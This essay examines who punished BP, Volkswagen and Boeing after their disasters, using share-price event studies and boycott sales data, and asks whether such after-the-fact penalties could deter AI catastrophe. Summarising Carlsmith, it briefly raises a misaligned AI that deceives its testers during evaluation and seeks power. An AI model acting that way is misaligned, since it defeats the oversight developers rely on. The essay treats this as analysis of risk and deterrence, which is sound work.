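# Who punished BP, Volkswagen and Boeing, and whether punishment after the fact could deter an irreversible AI catastrophe

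## The three disasters, who was harmed and how each came to light

When a company harms outsiders and the public finds out, customers can buy elsewhere, investors can sell their shares, regulators can fine the company, victims can sue, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. These are all punishments after the fact, meaning that they fall on a company because a harm has already happened. The prospect of punishment gives a company a reason to take care beforehand. The strength of that reason depends on which of these groups act, and on whose behalf.

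Three disasters offer good evidence because each became known worldwide and involved a company large enough for researchers to follow afterwards. In 2010 an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the rig Deepwater Horizon. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart.

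"Outsiders" needs a more exact meaning. A second party is someone who deals with the company, such as a customer, investor, supplier or employee. A third party has no dealings with the company but is harmed by it anyway. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles whose brake calipers might have had a fault that lengthened stopping distances. If the brakes fail, the same accident can injure the driver and a pedestrian. The driver can choose another make next time, but the pedestrian has no purchase to withhold, so the pedestrian's injury costs Volkswagen nothing unless a court, a regulator or a sympathetic car buyer steps in. Economists call such a harm a negative externality, and Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend less on preventing it than its prevention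 is worth to society.

### Where the question enters the debate on AI

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out one of the best-known arguments that advanced AI could end in permanent human disempowerment. The argument concerns AI agents that plan, understand their own situation and seek power in ways nobody intended, which Carlsmith calls misaligned. It works only if somebody deploys such an agent, and Carlsmith devotes a chapter to why anyone would.

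The chapter opens with reasons to expect the opposite. Carlsmith observes that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would not fly, so there would be no steady stream of crashes. Safety failures also bring backlash and expense to whoever caused them, as when the 737 MAX crashes, which the chapter misdates to 2017, cost Boeing tens of billions of dollars. Carlsmith later lists legal, regulatory and reputational consequences among the things that would discourage a developer from releasing a misaligned system. The report therefore already treats the punishment of harmful products as a consideration that its argument has to overcome.

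Two parts of Carlsmith's answer bear on punishment. First, a dangerous system may look useful and well behaved in testing, perhaps because it is deceiving its testers, and fear of the consequences does little to stop a developer who sees no danger. Second, a company may find it worthwhile to take a risk that is terrible for everyone else, an externality like that of carbon emissions. Carlsmith admits that the comparison is imperfect, since a large enough AI disaster would also harm the people who caused it. But any single release might add only a little to the danger, and small risks accumulate across many developers. Carlsmith also notes that drug companies compete hard without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and liability maintain the standard, and considers it an empirical question whether something similar will happen with AI.

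Other writers make this reply more confidently. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a robot that is sent to the store for paperclips "as quickly as possible" and ignores traffic laws. They argue that its owners would shut it down and redesign it at once, and that organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that a misaligned system does its job somewhat worse, and that an employer who cannot verify its aims has reason to prefer something else.

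Both arguments are mainly about users protecting themselves. They are persuasive when a bad system disappoints the person who pays for it, but much less so when the user is content and someone else is harmed. Narayanan and Kapoor do give one example of harm to others. Nuclear power's safety effects fell on local people, and the backlash in many countries is usually said to have severely damaged the industry. Most neighbours of a reactor are third parties, so third parties can sometimes punish an industry, although in this case they knew where the reactor was.

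That last condition often fails for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence published in February 2026, notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties and that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Company filings also leave out many AI risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the documents companies file with the US securities regulator, which must list any risk a reasonable investor would consider important. For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered the type of risk 67% of the time for system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but 2% of the time for damage to things like the information ecosystem or democratic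 processes.

Two incidents from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the difference. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of harm Alphabet's filings had warned of. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, and no filing before or after the event mentioned that type of risk. The share of incidents missing from filings depends on how finely one sorts the risks, and falls from 50% to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones. A risk absent from a filing may also cost the company money later. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if companies watch for harms that harm them too and largely ignore the rest.

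### Deepwater Horizon

BP was drilling the Macondo well, under about 1,500 metres of water off Louisiana, from a rig it leased from the contractor Transocean. On 20 April 2010 the crew was preparing to close the well and leave it for later production. Cement that another contractor, Halliburton, had pumped to the bottom did not keep the oil and gas out. A pressure test indicated a leak, but BP's supervisors and the rig crew settled on a harmless explanation and went ahead with replacing the heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater. The mud's weight had been holding the oil and gas down. Gas then rose up the pipe and exploded. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the sea floor that is supposed to cut the pipe and close the well in an emergency, failed to seal it. Eleven workers died, and the rig sank two days later.

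Nobody at BP knew that the well would blow out, but the company did not act on warnings it had. The presidential commission that investigated the spill reported in January 2011 that Halliburton's laboratory had found a similar cement mix unstable weeks before the job, and that one of the test results had reached BP in March without anyone remarking on it. The commission also found that many of the choices that raised the risk had saved BP and its contractors time and money. The findings point to carelessness under schedule pressure rather than a plan to deceive.

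Oil ran into the Gulf for 87 days. A federal judge later put the amount at 3.19 million barrels, and *Penalties for industrial accidents* (McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash, 2022) describes the spill as the largest marine oil spill in US history. The spill killed seabirds, turtles and dolphins and fouled beaches and marshes. At its peak, the government's fishing closure covered more than a third of the federal waters in the Gulf and put fishermen out of work. Hotels lost their summer guests.

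The public knew about the spill immediately. Television showed the rig burning, and within weeks anyone could watch live video of oil pouring from the broken pipe. McGuire and colleagues call the media attention overwhelming and add that environmental groups used the spill to press their wider aims, including climate policy. For a while, BP could keep only the rate of the leak in doubt. It stood by a public figure of about 5,000 barrels a day while some of its own engineers had much higher estimates. Outside scientists who measured the plume on the video soon estimated a rate many times higher than BP's public figure.

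### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In Volkswagen's case, by contrast, the wrongdoing was deliberate, the harm was invisible, and exposure took years. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog and fine particles. Around 2006, supervisors in Volkswagen's engine department concluded that they could not build a diesel that would sell and also meet the strict US limits about to take effect, as the company admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. So they had engineers write software to recognise laboratory tests from signs such as the car's speed over time and a steering wheel that never turned. This "defeat device", as regulators call such software, ran the car's pollution controls in full during a test but cut them back on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

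Engineers and supervisors in Volkswagen's diesel department plainly knew about the emissions fraud. How far up the company that knowledge went is still disputed. When a German court convicted four former managers of fraud in May 2025, prosecutors were still trying to establish how widely it had been known inside the company, according to Euronews' *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025).

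Volkswagen's cheating came to light because engineers measured emissions from cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show that diesels could be clean on American roads and hired a team at West Virginia University to check. The team put portable instruments in the back of three cars and drove them around California. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, but two Volkswagens did not, and one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. After the results appeared in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that hardly helped. California's air regulator kept testing. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device in early September 2015, only after regulators threatened to withhold approval of the next year's models. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company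 on September 18th, about seven years after it began selling the cars in America.

*Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (Steven Barrett, Raymond Speth and colleagues, 2015) estimated that the extra pollution from roughly 482,000 Volkswagen cars caused 59 early deaths in the United States from 2008 to 2015, with a 95% range of 10 to 150. The estimate combined road measurements, the distance the cars were estimated to have travelled, a model of how the gases spread and react in the air, and the known relation between air pollution and mortality. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, most of them in Europe, so the worldwide number of deaths must be considerably higher.

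No one can identify the 59 people, because the estimate adds up millions of small increases in risk. Each died of an ordinary heart or lung illness, somewhat earlier than they otherwise would have. There was no wreckage, and no family could attribute a death to a Volkswagen.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an update of an old airliner. Its larger engines sat further forward on the wing and tended to tip the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor for the plane's angle. If that sensor was wrong, the software could repeatedly force the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The federal appeals court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (5th Cir. 2026) attributes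 both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to the system.

Some people at Boeing knew about those changes. The company had designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to the lower speeds of take-off and climb. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, about this extension. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts in the charge. The charge concerns deception about how the system worked and what pilots needed to know, not knowledge that planes would crash.

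The FAA also relied heavily on Boeing to check its own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies that draws lessons from aviation, reports that Boeing had come to certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself. Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests in that process. In internal surveys, 39% of them said they felt undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised a safety concern.

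Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The crash was public within hours, but its cause was not, and suspicion first fell on the airline's maintenance and its pilots. Boeing issued instructions for handling a faulty sensor, pilots learned that MCAS existed, and the 737 MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll to 346. China grounded the plane the next day, and the United States did so two days later.

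### Sorting the victims

The spill comes closest to harming only third parties. A Louisiana oysterman who lost a season's work had no contract with BP, and his loss had nothing to do with whether he had ever bought its petrol. But the eleven people who died all worked on the rig, for Transocean or another contractor, and were there because BP was paying for the well. They belong with the second parties, although their deaths gave the public much of its reason for anger.

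Volkswagen deceived a second party, the buyers who had paid for a clean car and had not got one. They were a large group, easy to identify and able to prove their purchase. Their cars drove well, and the cheating put them in no more danger than anyone else on the street. They lost mostly money, much of it after the exposure, when the cars became hard to sell. The damage to health fell on everyone who breathed the air, including scattered third parties who mostly never knew they had a grievance.

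The 737 MAX is the hardest to classify. The crashes killed 330 passengers and 16 crew. The passengers bought their tickets from Lion Air or Ethiopian Airlines, so they were third parties under the definition, though they were also customers of Boeing's customers. Travellers who are afraid of a plane can refuse to board it, and an airline that expects empty seats can order from Airbus. Passengers' fear can therefore reduce Boeing's sales, while the oysterman and the asthmatic have no similar way to affect BP or Volkswagen.

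Boeing was accused of defrauding the government, and prosecutors at first treated the United States as the only victim of that crime, excluding the people who died in the crashes. They negotiated their 2021 agreement with Boeing without consulting the families. In October 2022, a federal court held that the company's conspiracy had directly harmed those who died, and that relatives who had come forward on their behalf counted as crime victims with legal rights, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

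These distinctions affect how to interpret each penalty. Any drivers who avoided BP's petrol stations were punishing the company on behalf of other people, since the petrol was as good as before. Someone who avoided Volkswagen in 2016 may have cared about air quality, or may not have wanted to be cheated or to own a car with a poor resale value. Either motive would reduce sales in the same way, but only concern about air quality would protect strangers. An airline that cancelled an order for the 737 MAX was protecting its passengers and its own business. Volkswagen's payments need to be interpreted with the same care, because they include compensation to vehicle owners, who were not the people breathing the fumes.

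Boeing's losses, which Carlsmith uses as an example, are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that companies pay when they harm outsiders. They show what happens when a product fails the people who rely on it. A catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI system would harm its users too, but most of the victims would never have chosen the system or paid for it. In that respect they would be more like residents of the Gulf coast than the passengers of Flight 302.

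## How researchers separate market punishment from legal penalties

Economists can use share prices to test whether a company loses more for harming its own customers than for harming strangers. When news of wrongdoing breaks, the company's shares usually fall. Investors may expect fines and lawsuits, but they may also expect customers to leave or lenders to charge higher interest. Since the early 1980s, economists have tried to separate these costs by subtracting fines, damages and other direct costs from the fall in the company's value. They treat the remainder as reputational loss, the only part of the fall that would still occur if regulators and courts did nothing.

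### Why customers might ignore harm to strangers

A customer who learns that a company has cheated other customers has reason to fear being next, and so pays less or buys elsewhere. A supplier in the same position may want cash on delivery instead of giving credit, and a lender may charge more. They are protecting themselves and need not be angry or public-spirited. The worse terms make the company bear part of the cost of its cheating.

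*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) describes a case in which this motive is missing. An electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, harming fishermen downstream. Like the pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes, the fishermen have no purchases to withhold. The company's customers could withhold theirs, but they gain nothing by going elsewhere if the dumping does not affect the quality of the plating.

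The same paper lists reasons why customers and others might respond anyway. Some buyers, employees and suppliers care about the environment and may boycott a polluter or ask for better terms. Customers may suspect that a company that falsifies its pollution records also cuts corners on its products. A waste incineration company with a bad record may struggle to find a town that will accept its next plant. In most of these cases people are protecting their own interests, and only the boycott requires them to give something up for strangers.

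A company's share price stays down when investors expect lower profits, not because they are punishing the company. If angry shareholders sold for less than the company's future profits were worth, other investors would normally buy the shares and the price would recover. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) defines reputational loss as the present value of the cash a company can expect to lose through lower sales and higher contracting and financing costs. Customers, suppliers and lenders would impose these losses, and the share price reflects investors' estimate of them. That estimate may be wrong, so a feared boycott would count as a reputational loss on the day of the news even if it never happened.

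### From a fall in price to a reputational loss

Shares move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with the company, so a researcher first has to estimate what the share would have done without the news. The usual method is an event study, which compares the share's actual return with the return that movements in the whole market would predict. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

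β is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is its usual return on a day when the market is flat. The researcher estimates both from the share's behaviour over an earlier period, often about a year. If a share has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero, the formula predicts that it will fall by 1.2% on a day when the market falls by 1%. If it falls by 3% instead, its abnormal return is −1.8%. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over a few days around the news to get the total effect, then multiplies that by the company's market value just before the news to convert it into money.

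The second step is the subtraction:

reputational loss = fall in value − fines − compensation − other direct costs

Both steps are difficult because bad news tends to come out in pieces. In the American accounting cases that Karpoff and colleagues studied, enforcement took more than 50 months on average, with separate announcements of the problem, the investigation, the charges and the settlement. Fines also come long after the share price first falls, but the researchers need to subtract the fine that investors expected on the day of the fall, which nobody recorded. They therefore assume that investors are right on average, and use the fines companies eventually paid as an estimate of what investors expected.

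### Forty British announcements

British financial regulation avoided much of this difficulty between 2001 and January 2011. During that period, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation on the same day. Investors rarely sued afterwards, so they learned of the offence and its full legal cost at the same time.

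In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2015), Armour, Mayer and Polo started with all 341 enforcement announcements of the period, 83 of which concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They removed cases in which the news had leaked, the compensation amount was unknown, the company had changed hands during the investigation, or other company news came out at the same time. This left 40 cases.

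In 26 of the 40 cases, the company had wronged second parties, for example by selling customers unsuitable mortgage investments or by telling its own investors important news too late. In the other 14, it had wronged third parties. Banks had neglected checks against money laundering, failed to report trades in other companies' shares properly, or traded in ways that distorted a market. Armour and colleagues measured the abnormal return from the day before the announcement to the day after.

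| Average, as a percentage of the company's value | All 40 cases | 26 second-party cases | 14 third-party cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in value | −1.68 | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fines | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Reputational loss | 1.41 | 2.31 | none (a gain of 0.43) |

An imaginary company worth £10 billion would lose £262 million of its value in the average second-party case. Fines and compensation would account for £31 million of that, and the remaining £231 million would be reputational loss. In the average third-party case, the company would pay a £19 million fine but its value would rise by £24 million, an unexplained gain of £43 million after accounting for the fine.

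That gain could easily be due to chance. If it is real, Armour and colleagues suggest that investors who knew a regulator had caught a bank breaking rules may have feared it had cheated its customers, and were relieved to learn it had only failed to report trades correctly. The difference between the two groups is less likely to be due to chance, and it passed both of the researchers' statistical tests.

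The researchers also checked whether the second-party losses were lost reputation. A company that has to stop selling a bad product also loses the profit from selling it, and the subtraction would wrongly count that lost profit as lost reputation. If lost profit explained the second-party losses, misconduct that had clearly made money should have led to larger losses than misconduct that had not, such as poor protection of customers' data. They found no such difference, although with 26 cases they could have missed a modest one.

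The paper is inconsistent about what it compares in its often-quoted finding that reputational losses are about nine times the penalties. The abstract, in both the working paper and the journal version, *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), puts reputational losses at "nearly nine times the size of fines". The introduction compares the whole share-price reaction with the financial penalties, and the conclusion compares abnormal losses with fines and compensation combined. Only the abstract's version roughly matches the paper's own averages. Across all 40 cases, the average reputational loss of 1.41% is 9.4 times the average fine of 0.15%, and 5.2 times fines and compensation combined. Neither ratio applies to wrongs against third parties, for which the study found no reputational loss.

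The third-party result is often cited, but it is uncertain because it rests on only 14 cases. Based on the paper's test statistic, the data are compatible with a true average reputational loss of up to about 1.8%. When the researchers put back most of the cases they had excluded, the third-party group grew to only 23 cases, and its average change in value stayed close to zero.

The two groups also contain different kinds of companies. Every third-party case involves a large financial group, such as HSBC, Deutsche Bank or Berkshire Hathaway, while the second-party cases include a furniture retailer, a car salvage business and several tiny firms listed on London's junior market. Reputational losses were proportionately larger at small companies. When Armour and colleagues controlled for company size, payment size, industry and period, the gap between second-party and third-party wrongs shrank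 from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 but remained statistically significant.

The nature of the wrongs also matters. Half of the third-party cases were failures to report transactions properly, such as the one for which HSBC paid £100,000. Few customers would have heard of such an offence, and fewer would have known whom it harmed. Even if a bank's customers ignored a reporting failure, they might still object to a more obvious harm, such as a poisoned river.

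In the VoxEU column *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, the three economists conclude that regulators should set much larger penalties for wrongs to third parties. This follows from a standard principle in the economics of crime, that the total penalty a company can expect should equal the harm it does to society. The law therefore has to supply whatever part of that penalty customers and lenders don't impose, which is all of it when they impose none. The column gives environmental crime as an example of a third-party wrong, but none of the 40 cases is environmental, so support for that example has to come from elsewhere.

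### Environmental violations

Lott and colleagues gathered 283 pollution cases from the *Wall Street Journal*'s index for 1980 to 1991. The victims in these cases are much more like the Gulf oysterman than the victims of a misfiled trade report are. The cases range from a chemical company that gave regulators false figures about its discharges into a West Virginia river to a burst tank that spread radioactive gas over part of Oklahoma. The company's shares fell abnormally by an average of 1.58% when the first report contained an allegation, and by 1.92% when it announced a charge or a lawsuit.

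Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that the falls in share value were about as large as the legal penalties. They concluded that polluters are disciplined mainly by legal and regulatory penalties, and little by reputation. The asset manager Mirova gives the main figures in a summary of the paper with the same title. The sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the researchers measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report. Allegations lowered share values by 1.69% on average, and formal charges by 1.58%.

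The researchers could find out what the company eventually paid in 148 of the cases. Fines or damage awards averaged $13.2 million, and the cost of cleaning up or complying with the law averaged $93.6 million. Together these penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's value, while the average loss in share value was 0.62%.

Investors probably already knew about some of the costs, which would explain why the subtraction implies that polluting improved these companies' reputations. In some cases the newspaper's first report was of a settlement, which may have been old news by then. When the researchers excluded those cases, they attributed about 20.5% of the fall in value to reputation, but that share was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Share prices did not fall more for one type of environmental harm than for another. They fell more when the eventual fine or damage award was larger,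 as you would expect if investors were mainly forecasting legal costs.

That account fits poorly with the finding that falls in value did not follow the size of the clean-up bill, even though clean-up cost several times as much as fines on average. Investors may have already known about contaminated sites, or may have found the bills too hard to predict. Legal penalties in general were hard to foresee. Lott and colleagues could explain very little of why one violation cost more than another. A few huge awards pulled the mean fine or award in their sample up to $9.43 million, while the median was only $600,000. An investor reading the first report of a spill could hardly have known whether the penalty would be typical or huge. Investors may therefore be right on average across hundreds of violations but badly wrong about any one of them.

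Earlier event studies had found surprisingly large losses after product recalls, frauds and similar events, and had attributed the unexplained part to reputation. But the method might have produced large unexplained losses regardless of what had happened. To test this, Jones and Rubin (2001), in *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms*, looked for events that caused ill will without making a company's product worse or betraying the trust of its workers or suppliers. They chose 73 harmful environmental events at electricity and oil companies, reported in the *Wall Street Journal* between 1970 and 1992, and found no significant overall response in share prices.

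Jones and Rubin infer that companies suffer reputational losses only for actions that harm their customers or suppliers. They also take the result as a sign that the large unexplained losses in other studies are real, since an unreliable method should have produced them here too. But oil and electricity are unusual products. Petrol buyers could easily have changed brands, because one company's petrol is much like another's. Households in the 1970s generally could not choose their electricity supplier, so they had little power to punish it.

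All of these samples end by 2000, before social media and before many investors began to screen companies for their environmental records. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, replicated the 2005 study's results for its original period, then applied the same design to more recent violations. The average fall in share value was smaller for these, and the reputational part was still statistically insignificant.

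Brady's (2018) thesis, *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, which covered 1980 to 2016, suggested that investors now pay more attention to environmental records and so find violations less surprising. On this view, reputational penalties might still appear over the longer term. The 2019 paper contains a simpler possible explanation. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen as a proportion of the companies' value, so investors had less to fear from each violation. If legal penalties are the main check on polluters, that check has weakened for the average large company.

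### Where reputation does most of the damage

Event studies have found reputational losses at companies that kept dishonest accounts. Karpoff, Lee and Martin collected all 585 cases from 1978 to 2002 in which American authorities took action over false financial records. For the 384 companies with enough data, they added up the abnormal returns on every date of relevant news. These companies lost 38% of their value on average, and about $152.5 billion in total.

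When a company's accounts exaggerate its assets, researchers must also subtract the part of the share price fall that corrects the exaggeration, because it would happen even if nobody punished the company. Karpoff and colleagues give the example of a company with $100 of assets on its books and shares worth 1.5 times as much, or $150. Its managers add $10 of imaginary assets, and the shares rise to $165. When the fraud comes out, $15 of the fall only restores the correct price. The researchers estimated this correction for each real company from the assets it later wrote off.

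Of the $152.5 billion, fines and investors' lawsuits accounted for 8.8% and the correction of inflated share prices for 24.5%. The remaining 66.6% was reputational loss, more than seven times the legal penalties. Karpoff and colleagues think even this is an underestimate, partly because about half of the companies failed or left the stock exchange, so any later losses went unmeasured.

The estimate of reputational loss depends heavily on what a researcher subtracts. Without the correction for inflated prices, reputation would have appeared to explain 91% of the loss. Even the smaller figure includes some costs that customers and lenders did not impose, such as managers' time dealing with investigators and the price of new accounting controls. But such errors would have to be enormous to make the result resemble the one for pollution. False accounts mainly hurt investors, whose money a company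 needs, and a lender has reason to charge more if it can no longer trust the borrower's figures.

Not every study of harm to second parties finds losses this large. Armour and colleagues cite a study by Haslem, Hutton and Smith of a large sample of corporate lawsuits, which found smaller reputational losses than earlier work. They think this may be because the sample included milder disputes that involved no regulator or mass lawsuit. Armour and colleagues say their own finding on the main contrast is consistent with most of the earlier literature, citing a 2012 survey by Karpoff.

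### Newer studies that partly disagree

Researchers using recent data have found more consistent market reactions to environmental harm. In a working paper for the Bank of France, Dees, Hanoune and Wegner (2026) examined 48 legal disputes over pollution, biodiversity loss and damage to ecosystems, involving 22 large companies in North America and Europe between 1996 and 2025. The disputes produced 123 dates on which something happened in court. The researchers predicted each share's normal return from the market's return and from the average differences in return between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares. They then measured abnormal returns, the differences between actual and predicted returns, over eleven days.

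Share values fell significantly after court decisions. In Europe they fell as soon as someone filed a complaint. The researchers read this early fall as a sign of a "reputational premium" linked to investors' concern for environmental and social issues.

The older theory predicts that shares will fall after a court decision, since the decision may cost the company money. The European result is harder for the theory to explain, but investors could mark the shares down after a complaint even if no customer cared, because the complaint is the first news that the company may have to pay damages. To show a reputational loss, the fall would have to exceed the legal costs that investors could reasonably expect at the time. The sample is also narrow, because the 123 dates come from only 22 companies and several belong to the same dispute.

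*Environmental Penalties and Green Talk*, by De Amicis and Falconieri, used a much larger sample of 1,705 environmental violations by 338 American parent companies from 2012 to 2022. Share prices fell abnormally in the three days around the announcement of a penalty, and fell further if investors saw the company as environmentally responsible. In quarterly calls with financial analysts, chief executives talked less about the environment just before a penalty became public, which suggests they thought their listeners cared about the subject. Analysts asked more about it afterwards.

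The larger fall at greener companies is the most interesting evidence for a reputational effect. Customers of a company that sells itself as green may be paying for that, and a violation shows that they are not getting it. The violation then harms customers as well as strangers, much as Volkswagen's did. But surprise could also explain the result. Investors may already expect violations from a company with a poor record, while a violation by a supposedly clean one may lead them to expect more fines. De Amicis and Falconieri cannot easily separate these explanations by subtracting penalties from the fall, because their penalty data often leave out cleanup costs, as they point out.

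Dang, Puwanenthiren and colleagues, in *Reputational Risk*, also found that companies with a greater environmental reputation risk were more likely to suffer sudden crashes in their share price, using American data from 2007 to 2021. A crash can occur because investors expect a lawsuit as well as because they expect a loss of customers, so this finding doesn't settle what caused the losses either. The newer work makes it hard to argue that investors ignore environmental harm, but it gives much less reason to think that customers and lenders would punish that harm if the law did not.

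### Why a single famous disaster is harder to measure

Event studies work best on many companies at once. A company's shares also respond to rumours, results and rivals' news, and these influences tend to cancel out across hundreds of cases but remain in the estimate for a single one. A very large fall in the share price will still stand out, but the reputational loss is hard to isolate. Researchers have to subtract the legal and clean-up costs that investors expected, and the legal bill for a major disaster may take years to settle. Two researchers who choose different estimates of the bill could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Suppose a company loses $50 billion in value. Its reputational loss was $30 billion if investors expected legal and clean-up costs of $20 billion, but zero if they expected $60 billion.

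The averages may also be a poor guide to an exceptional event. The typical fine was small, and ordinary customers never heard about most of the 478 violations, so they could not have boycotted the companies over them. Publicity on the scale of Deepwater Horizon's may well drive away customers whom a short item in the *Wall Street Journal* would never reach. Sales records can test this more directly than share prices, because they show what customers did, while share prices depend on what investors expected.

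## Whether customers bought less

Sales records directly test whether people will punish a company for harming strangers. Petrol is a good product to test because an American driver angry about the Gulf oil spill in 2010 could usually find another brand nearby that was just as good. Common Dreams' *Boycott BP* (2010) asked readers that May to pledge not to buy BP's petrol for at least three months. It quoted a 2006 *BusinessWeek* remark that neither an oil spill in Alaska nor an explosion at a Texas refinery had damaged the BP brand, and said that this time had to be different.

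Drivers had little self-interested reason to boycott BP. One person's purchases are too small to change what an oil company does, so a boycotter gives up some convenience for no visible result. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings 2020) compares boycotting with voting, which people also do although a single vote almost never decides an election.

### BP's petrol stations

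Barrage and colleagues followed 5,526 petrol stations on the East Coast, in the Midwest and on the Gulf Coast from January 2009 to December 2010. They estimated each station's margin per gallon by subtracting the state's wholesale price from the price at the pump. For 4,997 stations, they also knew how much petrol was bought with fleet cards, which are payment cards that businesses and local governments give their drivers.

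Petrol margins move for many reasons, so the researchers needed stations that showed what would have happened without the spill. A rival across the road from a BP station would be a poor choice, because it might pick up BP's lost customers or cut its own price to match BP's. They therefore used stations of other brands in postal districts that had no BP station. The estimated effect is the difference between two changes:

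effect = (BP after − BP before) − (others after − others before)

Between late April and mid-September 2010, when officials declared the well dead, the average margin was 5.6 cents a gallon higher than before the spill at the comparison stations and 4.5 cents higher at BP stations, so the effect was −1.1 cents. Fleet-card sales fell by about 1.6% at BP stations and grew by 2.6% at the comparison stations, for an effect of −4.2%.

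The monthly estimates vary a good deal around those averages.

| Month in 2010 | Effect on BP stations' margin, cents per gallon | Effect on fleet-card sales |
|---|---|---|
| May | −2.9 | −4.2% |
| June | −1.5 | −7.5% |
| July | −0.3 | −5.3% |
| August | −1.4 | −6.7% |
| September | +0.5 | −1.1% |
| October | −0.7 | −2.5% |
| November | +0.1 | −3.9% |
| December | −0.7 | −4.8% |

The margin estimates for July, September and November could easily be due to chance, as could the sales estimate for September. Margins had mostly recovered by the autumn, but fleet-card sales were still 4.8% down in December, when the data end.

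A fall of 2.9 cents sounds trivial, but a typical American station in 2010 added only 16.3 cents to the wholesale price of a gallon, so BP stations lost about 18% of their margin in May. Lower sales made the loss larger. Take an imaginary station that would normally have sold 100,000 gallons that month at the typical margin:

without the spill: 100,000 gallons × 16.3 cents = $16,300

with the spill: 95,800 gallons × 13.4 cents = $12,837

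The station loses about $3,460, or 21% of what it would have earned on petrol before paying its staff and rent. Using the average effects for the whole period of the spill, the loss is about 11%. The calculation assumes that ordinary drivers cut back as much as fleet-card holders did, and nobody knows whether they did. A town council may have avoided BP for political reasons that a commuter did not share, and a delivery driver may have cared less than either of them. For the same reason, the figures can't be used to estimate the national loss.

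Little of this money came directly from BP. Independent dealers own or lease most American petrol stations and sign long contracts to sell a particular brand, so a boycott first hurts a local business that had no part in drilling the well. A *Los Angeles Times* editorial at the end of May 2010 called the stations the wrong target for this reason. Some of the pressure did reach BP, and the Associated Press reported in late June that the company was giving station owners financial help. Dealers could also switch to another brand, and Barrage and colleagues found that in areas where BP had advertised little before the spill, its share of stations fell by about 6%. They treat this result as only suggestive because they could not account for later marketing by BP and its rivals. BP also made most of its money by producing oil and gas, which it could sell on the world market even if American drivers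 avoided its stations.

The boycott probably cost BP's competitors money too. When the researchers added nearby rivals to the comparison group, the estimated fall in BP's margin shrank from 1.1 to 0.7 cents, which suggests that the rivals had partly matched BP's lower prices. Drivers who kept buying BP petrol paid less for it.

### Who boycotted, and for how long

A second study, *Egregiousness and Boycott Intensity* by Wang, Lee and Polonsky, measured the boycott by the fall in BP's market share in 257 American counties. It separated how bad the spill was, measured by the official daily estimate of leaking oil, from how much local people minded it, measured by an area's environmentalism and distance from the Gulf. The boycott grew when the official estimate rose, and it was stronger in areas with stronger environmentalism and in areas closer to the Gulf. An earlier paper by some of the same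 researchers, *A behavioural study of consumer boycott* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2012), had found a small but significant fall in BP's sales in states on or near the Gulf, compared with states farther away.

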